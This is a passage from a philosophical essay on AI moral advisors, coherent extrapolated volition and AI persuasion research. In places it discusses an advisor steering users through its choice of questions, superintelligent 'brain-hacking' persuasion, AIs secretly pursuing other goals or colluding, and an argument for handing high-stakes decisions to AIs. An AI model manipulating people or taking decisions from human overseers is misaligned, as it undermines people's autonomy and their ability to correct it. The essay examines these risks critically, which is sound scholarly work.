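Independence is even less plausible for idealized people, because CEV extrapolates them as having "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants them to influence one another, partly because he thinks social life contributes to niceness. He also expects some wishes to add up, like those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, and others to cancel, like those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other. So the 0.98 is a best case. The number of effectively independent judges among eight billion idealized people might be quite small, and an advisor that tells them all the same thing reduces it to one.

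Telling idealized people what is good would also hide disagreement that the AI needs to know about. On Yudkowsky's account, wishes count for more when people hold them with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it should be easier for opposition to block coherence than for support to create it. A verdict from a trusted advisor could make supporters more settled and win over people who would have objected. Yudkowsky allows that the extrapolation might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, and thinks the AI should then fail visibly. If everyone had heard the same verdicts, that visible failure might never happen.

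### Warnings and instructions

The AI might still use verdicts that nobody understands, if it gave more weight to some than to others. Yudkowsky proposes something like this for very distant volitions, the wishes of future selves whom we would find incomprehensible. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that we can grasp. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Steering humanity into a narrow range of possible futures should take more agreement than keeping it out of one. He soon had doubts about putting such rules in the AI's initial code, because they might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

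A bare verdict, like a distant volition, comes without a reason the hearer can grasp, and some arithmetic supports treating it the same way. Suppose Fred has 100 options, 10 of them wrong, and the advisor condemns 95% of wrong acts and 5% of innocent ones. On average it condemns 9.5 of the wrong options and 4.5 of the innocent ones. If Fred avoids everything it condemns, 86 options remain, and the chance that one picked at random is wrong falls from 10% to about 0.6%. He loses four or five innocent options, which hardly matters when he has so many others.

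Now suppose Fred has a duty to do exactly one of the 100 things, and the advisor judges each separately, with the same error rates. On average it correctly identifies the duty 0.95 times and wrongly calls 4.95 other options duties. So when it tells him he must do something, the chance that he really must is only about 16%. He would need a much more accurate advisor to follow such instructions safely.

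How much a verdict leaves open is a better test of which kind it is than how the advisor words it. "It is wrong to keep more than half your income" sounds like a warning, but it requires something quite specific. "Eating cows is wrong" leaves Fred thousands of other things to eat, while a rancher who hears the same words may have to find another way to make a living.

A rule that favors warnings also favors whatever already exists, which is harmless in the case of cheesecake. But an advisor could have warned a government in 1800 not to abolish slavery, and if the government had listened, people would have remained enslaved. Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty about checking the AI by appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and could only approve it or stop it. He points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and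 asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

Fred can treat the verdict on beef as a warning and stop eating it. For an AI with power over the whole world, acting on the same verdict might mean closing every slaughterhouse against the wishes of the workers and the people who eat the meat. The verdict then looks much more like an instruction than a warning. It may therefore be reliable enough to justify changing one man's diet but not to justify a ban.

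### Handing over the decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, which would give them much more than a veto. This amounts to the argument from risk on the largest scale. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that AIs could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change, so they would make fewer terrible mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger's pen name, and Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay in June 2026 as a personal guest post.

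An obvious alternative is for AIs to advise and people to decide. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would listen, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and people are likely to most resist the corrections they most need. On this view, giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The essay's unusual reply to pessimists is that if people won't defer, their deference should be made unnecessary.

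The AIs must also be reflective, in the sense that moral arguments sometimes change their priorities. Bentham's Bulldog fears that AIs that merely preserved present values would also preserve present mistakes, as they would have in any earlier century. He guesses that a world organized around a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one organized around the correct view, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. A world with no moral guidance would then lose over 99% of the possible value. Without these guesses, the case for taking large risks to avoid such a world is much weaker.

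Before the handoff, the AIs would have to meet six conditions:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find the moral truth, and sometimes hold views that people don't.
- **No lock-in.** They remain willing to change their values for good reasons.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable, unlike those of current systems.
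- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions they receive.
- **Testing.** They have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for instance in running a company.

Critics may object that this takes away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand power to representatives, and that most future minds may be digital, so a government of humans alone would exclude nearly everyone. Humans could also keep the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the AIs. The comparison with representatives is weak because voters can remove them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handoff reversible through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its destiny to an "external god", even a humane one, and he hopes people will eventually grow up enough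 to vote directly.

A related worry is that the AIs might discover moral truths that we don't care about. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to wanting a drink only because you don't know it is poisoned. If you would reject the drink after learning more, you have a reason to reject it now, and likewise you have a reason to pursue whatever you would care about after ideal reflection. This argument is much less persuasive if, as Carlsmith argues, there are many possible idealized selves and you still have to choose between them.

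If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to follow a kind of parliament, in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the share of humans who would hold it after ideal reflection. Allocating the seats requires something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If people reflected by asking the AIs which theory was best, the AIs would in effect decide the allocation themselves.

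The greatest difficulty is telling whether the second condition has been met. Bentham's Bulldog suggests philosophy benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers. These might show that an AI argues well, but the credentials problem arises wherever the AI claims to see something that philosophers have missed. The essay recommends first establishing the AI's aptitude, then asking it whether its conclusions are objectively right. To guard against any one company's narrow interests, governments could also require the leading companies' AIs to converge on a plan before handing over power, with investigators watching for collusion. But AIs with similar training could share a mistake without colluding.

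Suppose 1,000 cities face the same moral decision, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. About 400 will go wrong, and they will have 600 others to learn from. If all of them instead follow one AI that is right 95% of the time, there is a 95% chance that none goes wrong and a 5% chance that they all do, which averages out to 50 cities going wrong. The duty to minimize risk favors the AI, at least for a single decision. If the cities all go wrong, a right to take decisions back from the AI will help only if somebody still disagrees with it and the others are willing to listen.

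## Telling with reasons, and how it differs from mere persuasion

If the thousand cities could ask the AI for its reasons, some of them might notice when the reasons were bad. Fred's advisor can also give reasons, and can do so without announcing a verdict. Suppose Fred already believes that kicking a dog for fun is wrong because it hurts the dog. The advisor might say any of four things to him about beef, each leaving him to do more of the reasoning himself than the one before.

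| What the advisor offers | Example | What Fred has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Eating cows is wrong." | Trust in the advisor |
| Verdict with reasons | "Eating cows is wrong because they suffer for a meal you could do without." | A judgement about whether the reason supports the verdict |
| Reasons without a verdict | "Cows suffer in slaughterhouses, and you could eat well without beef." | The verdict |
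| Questions only | "You wouldn't kick a dog. What is different about a cow?" | The reasons and the verdict |

### When telling gives understanding

Giving Fred reasons for a verdict doesn't guarantee that he understands it. Mogensen gives the example of Danielle, whose friend tells her that a war is unjust and why. If Danielle takes both the verdict and the reasons on trust, she seems to depend on her friend as much as if she had heard only the verdict.

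In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd agrees that Danielle's case is a problem, but he thinks other hearers can gain understanding from what someone tells them. Hearers always contribute something, if only the concepts they need to understand the words, and sometimes they contribute a lot. If someone reports the discovery of an unknown painting by Frida Kahlo, a person who has never heard of Kahlo learns one isolated fact, while a fan learns more because she can connect it with what she already knows about Kahlo's life and work. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the hearer's existing beliefs play a significant part in explaining and justifying what she ends up with.

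In one of his moral cases, a girl called Sarah knows that it is wrong to hit her sister to win an argument, and she knows why: hitting would hurt her sister. She hasn't thought about her brother in this way, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. In the other case, Sascha thinks that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures for pleasure. He orders cuttlefish, and his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. On Boyd's account, a speaker's testimony gives a hearer moral understanding if:

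- the speaker tells the hearer that a moral claim is true because of some reason;
- the hearer already grasps a closely related moral claim and the reasons for it; and
- the hearer regards the speaker as trustworthy, at least implicitly.

The new claim then fits into a structure the hearer already has, much as a student "just gets it" when a teacher relates a new topic to an old one.

A critic may say that Audrey only told Sascha a fact about cuttlefish and that he drew the moral conclusion himself. Boyd replies that she made a moral claim and supported it with the fact, which she chose because she knew what Sascha already believed. That is true, but Sascha would presumably have put down his fork if she had said only that cuttlefish are intelligent. Sarah's case is better evidence for Boyd's view, because she surely knows that her brother can feel pain and needed to see that his pain counts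 in the same way as her sister's.

Boyd's account faces a more serious difficulty when trust fails. Boyd distinguishes a source of understanding from a mere cause of it. Suppose a logic professor suggests that a student try a proof by contradiction, and the student finds the proof. If she later stops trusting the professor, she still understands the theorem, so his remark was only a cause. But if Sarah stopped trusting her mother, Boyd says, she would give up the belief about her brother and the understanding that came with it. This is odd, because if Sarah really sees that hitting hurts her brother just as it hurts her sister, doubts about her mother shouldn't make her lose that understanding. If she does lose it, she probably hadn't seen it for herself.

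The logic student is the better model for an extrapolation. If Fred still holds the view after the AI stops endorsing it, it matters little whether the AI was a source or a cause of the view.

Cooperative testimony depends on what the hearer already accepts. Fred condemns cruelty to dogs, so the advisor can point out that the same reason applies to cows, and Fred may understand at once. If he had never given any weight to animal pain, he would have no related claim to connect the new one to, and the advisor's reasons would seem to him like more bare assertions. So an advisor can most easily explain what Howell calls derivative conclusions, which follow from values that Fred already has.

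### Machines that show and machines that tell

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) approach the question of how to build an advisor that people learn from by distinguishing telling from showing. Suppose Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who will believe him, or he can point at the window and let her see the rain. In the first case, which they call deference, Sonja's belief depends on Rahij's reliability, while in the second, which they call inspiration, it depends on her own eyes.

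Landes and colleagues describe two kinds of advisor. An authority machine issues directives, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak", and its designers want users to follow them exactly. An inspiration machine helps users make up their own minds. They prefer the inspiration machine because they think moral advice should improve people's motives, and obeying directives leaves motives as they were. They also worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability that people stop using. If an authority machine breaks down, its users are no better than before they had it, and may be worse.

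They use this test to reject some designs that seem to respect the user. In one, the user enters his own ranking of values, and the machine tells him what follows from it. He still has to accept conclusions he hasn't reasoned through, and nothing prompts him to question the ranking. Since people tend to think their own values better than other people's, they can easily put too much trust in a machine that repeats those values back.

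They favor a Socratic advisor, which Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It mostly asks questions, such as what you mean by a word, whether a reason is your last one, and whether you see that two of your claims contradict each other. It can also supply relevant facts and point out biases. It might keep asking Fred why he minds about dogs until he finds a difference between dogs and cows or admits that he can't.

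Grammar doesn't distinguish the two kinds of machine. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but most people would hear a verdict in it. Conversely, the machine might assert that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure, and a user who treats this as something to argue with may learn what he thinks of that reason. According to Landes and colleagues, the difference depends on users' attitude to the output. Designers therefore need to keep users from regarding the machine as either an authority or a joker, since in both cases they won't think for themselves. For example, Sonja ignores Rahij when he teases her about her statistics, as he always does, but she checks them when a colleague trained in statistics asks her the same thing.

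Landes and colleagues think inspiration has the advantage that the speaker needn't be sincere or knowledgeable. Rahij's joke, for example, could lead Sonja to find a real mistake in her paper. This makes inspiration attractive for AI, whose beliefs and intentions are hard to establish. But the advantage covers only the one thing Sonja checks, and Rahij also chooses where to direct her attention. An advisor that wanted Fred to go on eating beef could ask him a hundred fair questions about ranchers' livelihoods, the taste of steak and the uncertainty of animal psychology, and never ask about the dog. Fred would answer each question for himself, but the advisor would have determined his conclusion by choosing the questions.

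### Arguments and spirals

The LessWrong article on extrapolated volition tries to rule out such steering by letting a person consider more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations, and this counts as a proper improvement. But a superintelligence that searched for everything that would change his mind might find a pattern of rotating spirals that did so by exploiting a quirk of the human visual system. The theory therefore needs to separate valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds.

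Success at persuading can't be what separates telling with reasons from mere persuasion. The spiral persuades people but is not an argument. No moral argument will move the article's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, so if a valid argument had to persuade every possible mind, there would be no valid moral arguments. Some legitimate influences are not arguments. In another of the article's examples, you campaign against green shoes out of what you take to be goodwill, but change your mind when a printout of your emotions shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them.

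In the LessWrong article, which influences are legitimate depends on conditions "that we would endorse". For Fred, this means the standards of argument that he would accept, and he may change those standards as he thinks. An AI could exploit this by first persuading Fred that a wiser being's say-so is itself a valid argument, so that every verdict it gives him meets his standards. The obvious precaution is to screen the AI's first arguments by the standards Fred had before it spoke, and to let him revise the standards only through arguments that pass the current ones. Yudkowsky handles wisdom in a similar way, with each step using only what earlier steps have produced. The precaution slows the AI's influence on Fred's standards, though a patient AI could still shift them gradually.

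Applying the standards also takes a kind of evaluative knowledge, because "valid" is an evaluative word, but this knowledge is often about reasoning rather than right and wrong. Fred can recognize a false premise, a contradiction or a spiral without any opinion about cows. A theorist who follows Firth and withholds ethical facts from the idealized person could therefore allow that person these standards without circularity.

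Standards of reasoning don't always separate telling with reasons from mere persuasion. Velleman's objection to Brandt applies here, because the way the AI tells a true story can move Fred. Suppose the AI tells him the life story of one cow, with her name, her calf and her last morning, and he gives up beef. Someone who thinks cows matter a great deal will say that the story corrected a blind spot, while someone who thinks they matter little will say that it exploited his sentimentality. The story contains no falsehood and no fallacy, so standards of reasoning don't settle the dispute.

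Fred could ask whether an influence would still affect him if he knew how it worked. Flattery usually fails this test, because people discount praise once they see its purpose. A reason usually passes. The cow's suffering, for example, remains a reason after Fred learns that the advisor mentioned it to change his mind. The life story might pass too, so the test detects tricks but doesn't settle the hard cases.

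### What being convinced is worth

Suppose the advisor argues that eating cows is wrong, and Fred finds the argument convincing. He feels that he has seen the truth for himself. He should trust that feeling less the more easily the same advisor could have convinced him of something false.

Say that when the advisor argues for a true conclusion, it convinces Fred 90% of the time, and when it argues for a false one, it convinces him 80% of the time. He starts at 0.3. The probability that eating cows is wrong and he finds the case convincing is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it isn't wrong and he finds the case convincing anyway is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. So his new probability should be

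0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) ≈ 0.33.

An eloquent explanation can be much weaker evidence than a bare verdict from an advisor who is better at telling wrong acts from innocent ones. If an advisor condemns 95% of wrong acts and 5% of innocent ones, a condemnation from them raises the probability that an act is wrong from 0.3 to 0.89. An explanation may barely change that probability, even if it leaves the listener feeling certain.

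He would learn more if such a persuasive advisor made its case and failed to convince him, because his probability should then fall to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.14) ≈ 0.18.

Fred might object that he isn't a gauge that flips to "convinced", because he has followed the argument and now has the reasons themselves, which are evidence about cows. That would be a good reply if he could tell when he had really followed an argument. But the 80% figure means that when the conclusion is false, he usually still thinks he has. Going over the steps again won't help much if the advisor's skill lies in making bad steps look good. He needs a check that the advisor doesn't influence, such as looking up a claim himself or trying the argument on a friend who hasn't met the advisor.

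The advisor's choice of side may also be evidence. If the advisor is a good judge and argues only for conclusions it believes, Fred should give weight to the fact that it argued against beef. But that fact only gives him a bare verdict alongside the argument, and he has to assess it as he would any other, by asking how reliable the advisor is.

It might seem that Fred could never learn the two percentages, since he would have to know which conclusions were true. He can at least learn their sum. The following method is a sketch and doesn't come from the literature. Let *t* be the rate at which the advisor convinces him of true conclusions and *f* the rate for false ones. Take many yes-or-no moral questions. On each, the advisor argues for "yes" to one copy of the idealized Fred and for "no" to another copy. If each question has one right answer, exactly half of these arguments are for true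 conclusions. Suppose the copies end up convinced 85% of the time overall. Then

(*t* + *f*) / 2 = 0.85, so *t* + *f* = 1.7.

Since *t* can't be more than 1, *f* is at least 0.7. The advisor's argument against beef would therefore raise Fred's probability from 0.3 to at most 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.38. So Fred can work out, without knowing any moral truths, that this advisor's arguments should hardly move him.

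### Hearing the best case for each side

A natural remedy is to let Fred hear the best cases for and against eating cows before he makes up his mind. If the figures of 90% and 80% still hold and his reactions to the two cases are independent, there is an 18% chance that only the true side convinces him (0.9 × 0.2) and an 8% chance that only the false side does (0.8 × 0.1). If only the case against eating cows convinces him, his probability that eating cows is wrong should rise from 0.3 to about 0.49. If only the case for it convinces him, that probability should fall to about 0.16.

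Hearing both sides is therefore considerably more informative than hearing one, but only when he finds exactly one case convincing. The other 74% of the time he finds both convincing or neither, and he should stay at 0.3. That will be frustrating, but it is better than becoming certain after hearing only the side that spoke first.

If Fred hears brilliant cases for and against slavery, he shouldn't end up halfway between them. Two equally convincing cases give him no reason to move, so if he was nearly certain that slavery was wrong, he should remain so. People sometimes worry that this procedure gives bad positions a false respectability, and the risk is that he treats a draw as a reason for doubt.

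The AI can also cheat in subtler ways. If it writes both cases, it can make one of them slightly worse, and Fred may not be able to tell whether the position is weak or just badly argued. Separate advisors, each trying to win, would reduce this risk if they were about equally capable. Somebody must also decide what the sides are. A contest between "eating cows is wrong" and "eating cows is fine" leaves out the view that it is fine to eat cows that have lived well. And hearing both sides helps Fred only if, when both argue well, the true side convinces him more often than the false one.

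### Reasons that nobody can follow

Some reasons may be too difficult for Fred to assess, however honestly the advisor presents them. They belong at the far end of Yudkowsky's scale of distance, where Fred would find his own volition "blankly incomprehensible". At the near end, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. This sounds like cooperative testimony, in which he already has the structure and the explanation fills a gap in it.

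Agreement after an explanation is a risky measure when the explainer is very persuasive. If an advisor can convince Fred of 80% of false conclusions, then he would readily agree with most false conclusions "if explained", and they will seem close to him. Yudkowsky also says that distance depends on whether the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps. This helps, because a trick is not a firm step, but the AI must then be able to tell arguments from tricks before it can measure distance.

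Yudkowsky considers volitions we could not understand by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers can build a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one, then try to follow it themselves. He thinks both parties would recommend extrapolating people to a medium distance, far enough to correct deep mistakes. The terrorists expect the correction to favor Islam, and he expects otherwise. He imagines they would all shrug about long-distance volitions and leave that decision to people's medium-distance selves. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason". Otherwise, he says, he finds it hard to remember why he cares.

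Fred doesn't need to understand why the distant volition wants what it wants, but he should understand why he is trusting it. Similarly, a patient may be unable to follow an operation but understand why the hospital licensed her surgeon. Fred's reason might be that his medium-distance self, whom he could come to understand, had examined the distant one and approved. Each self vouches for the next and needs to understand only its neighbor. But small errors can add up along such a chain. If every link is 95% reliable and a single failure spoils the result, a chain of ten links is right about 60% of the time.

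A comprehensible reason of this kind gives Fred grounds to trust a source but none that bear on cows, so he is deferring again. If the source is a better judge of morality and not merely better informed, this is the pure moral deference that pessimists distrust, and it seems to be the most anyone could have when the reasons are beyond human understanding.

There is some reason for an AI carrying out CEV to act without explaining itself, even when people could follow the explanation. If a superintelligence can convince people of nearly anything, their agreement after hearing its argument is no check on whether it is right. The argument will also have changed the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve, whereas silence leaves the living Fred's opinions alone.

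If the CEV ended beef farming without giving reasons, Fred's neighbor the rancher would lose his living and never hear why. In describing a pleasant world that a CEV might produce, Yudkowsky suggested that it should set a few background rules, much like laws of nature, and leave the details of people's lives alone. The rules "should not be inscrutable", and people should be able to learn and understand all of them. The rancher could then know the rules and plan around them, as he plans around the weather. He still wouldn't understand the moral reason for them unless he worked it out or another human explained it to him.

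### How people respond to reasons from a machine

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out whether people weigh an AI's moral reasons or go along with its conclusion. Their three online studies of people in Britain used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others instead of trolley problems. In one scenario, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online.

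In their first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. The advice favored the selfish option for some readers and the altruistic option for others. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a fictitious philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher more reliable.

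In the second study, 490 participants judged a dilemma, chatted with an AI advisor, read its advice, and judged the dilemma again. The researchers had instructed the advisor to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, people rated the useless version about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Yet its advice on the dilemma shifted their judgments as much as the helpful version's did. Participants' answers changed by 18.5 points on average.

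This might mean that people ignored the advisor and judged its reasons on their merits, which would be encouraging. Landes, Francis and Everett tested that explanation in the third study, with 663 people. All of them received selfish advice, in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** the same advice as in the earlier studies, for instance that selling for $300 makes financial sense and that your uncle will probably understand.
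- **No reasons:** a recommendation to sell for more, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length.
- **Absurd reasons:** for instance, that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than no reasons. Across these two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option, with a partial eta squared of 0.13 (a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of the variation an effect accounts for). With no reasons, the shift was about 7 points. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise, and the difference between the no-reasons and absurd-reasons groups had a partial eta squared of 0.09. The researchers had not predicted this backfire, so they advise caution about it.

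They conclude that people go along with a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and withdraw when they see something obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification did not change how much ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma influenced people.

The evidence for deference is suggestive but incomplete. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, and the study could have missed a small real difference. More importantly, the good reasons mostly spelled out what people could already see from reading about the laptop, such as that $300 is more than $200, so we shouldn't expect them to have had much effect. The result might be different for a question like Fred's, where an advisor could tell him things about cows that he had never heard.

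New information does seem to matter a great deal in another recent set of experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the attitude experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

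| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters again, after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

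The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In another experiment, on real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than human debaters because it supplies more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports their explanation, but coaching had led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation without making them significantly more persuasive.

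A shift in someone's rating doesn't measure truth, and nobody in these conversations heard an equally capable AI argue the other side, so the experiments can't give the 90% or the 80% for any advisor. They do show that an advisor can gain influence by outpacing its listener, which suggests another remedy for the living Fred. He could make the advisor write short messages and wait between them. That would give him time to check what it tells him, and he would lose little except its advantage in speed.

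### From the participants to the idealized Fred

All these participants were ordinary people who spent a few minutes on questions with little at stake for them, while the idealized Fred has a year. If AI persuades people by producing claims faster than they can weigh them, someone who thought much faster might resist it, at least until the AI sped up too. So a finding that living people follow a recommendation without weighing the reasons doesn't show that their idealized selves would.

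This matters to whoever builds the model of Fred, because the model starts from his present dispositions. If one of them is to go along with whatever seems good enough, more time to think will not remove it unless he spends that time thinking about the disposition itself. Advice on both sides of the laptop dilemma swayed people. If the model of Fred is given recommendations, with or without reasons, the extrapolation might only reflect which ones it was given.

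In the third study, participants mostly said that the advice hadn't affected their answers, and rejected the idea that the AI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Perhaps they didn't notice its effect or didn't want to admit it, but they seem to disapprove of being influenced this way. If the conditions on legitimate influence are those that people would endorse, this is some evidence that many of them would want the extrapolation to leave out this disposition to follow a bare recommendation. Fred may be an exception, so the AI would have to consult its model of him before telling that model anything about cows.
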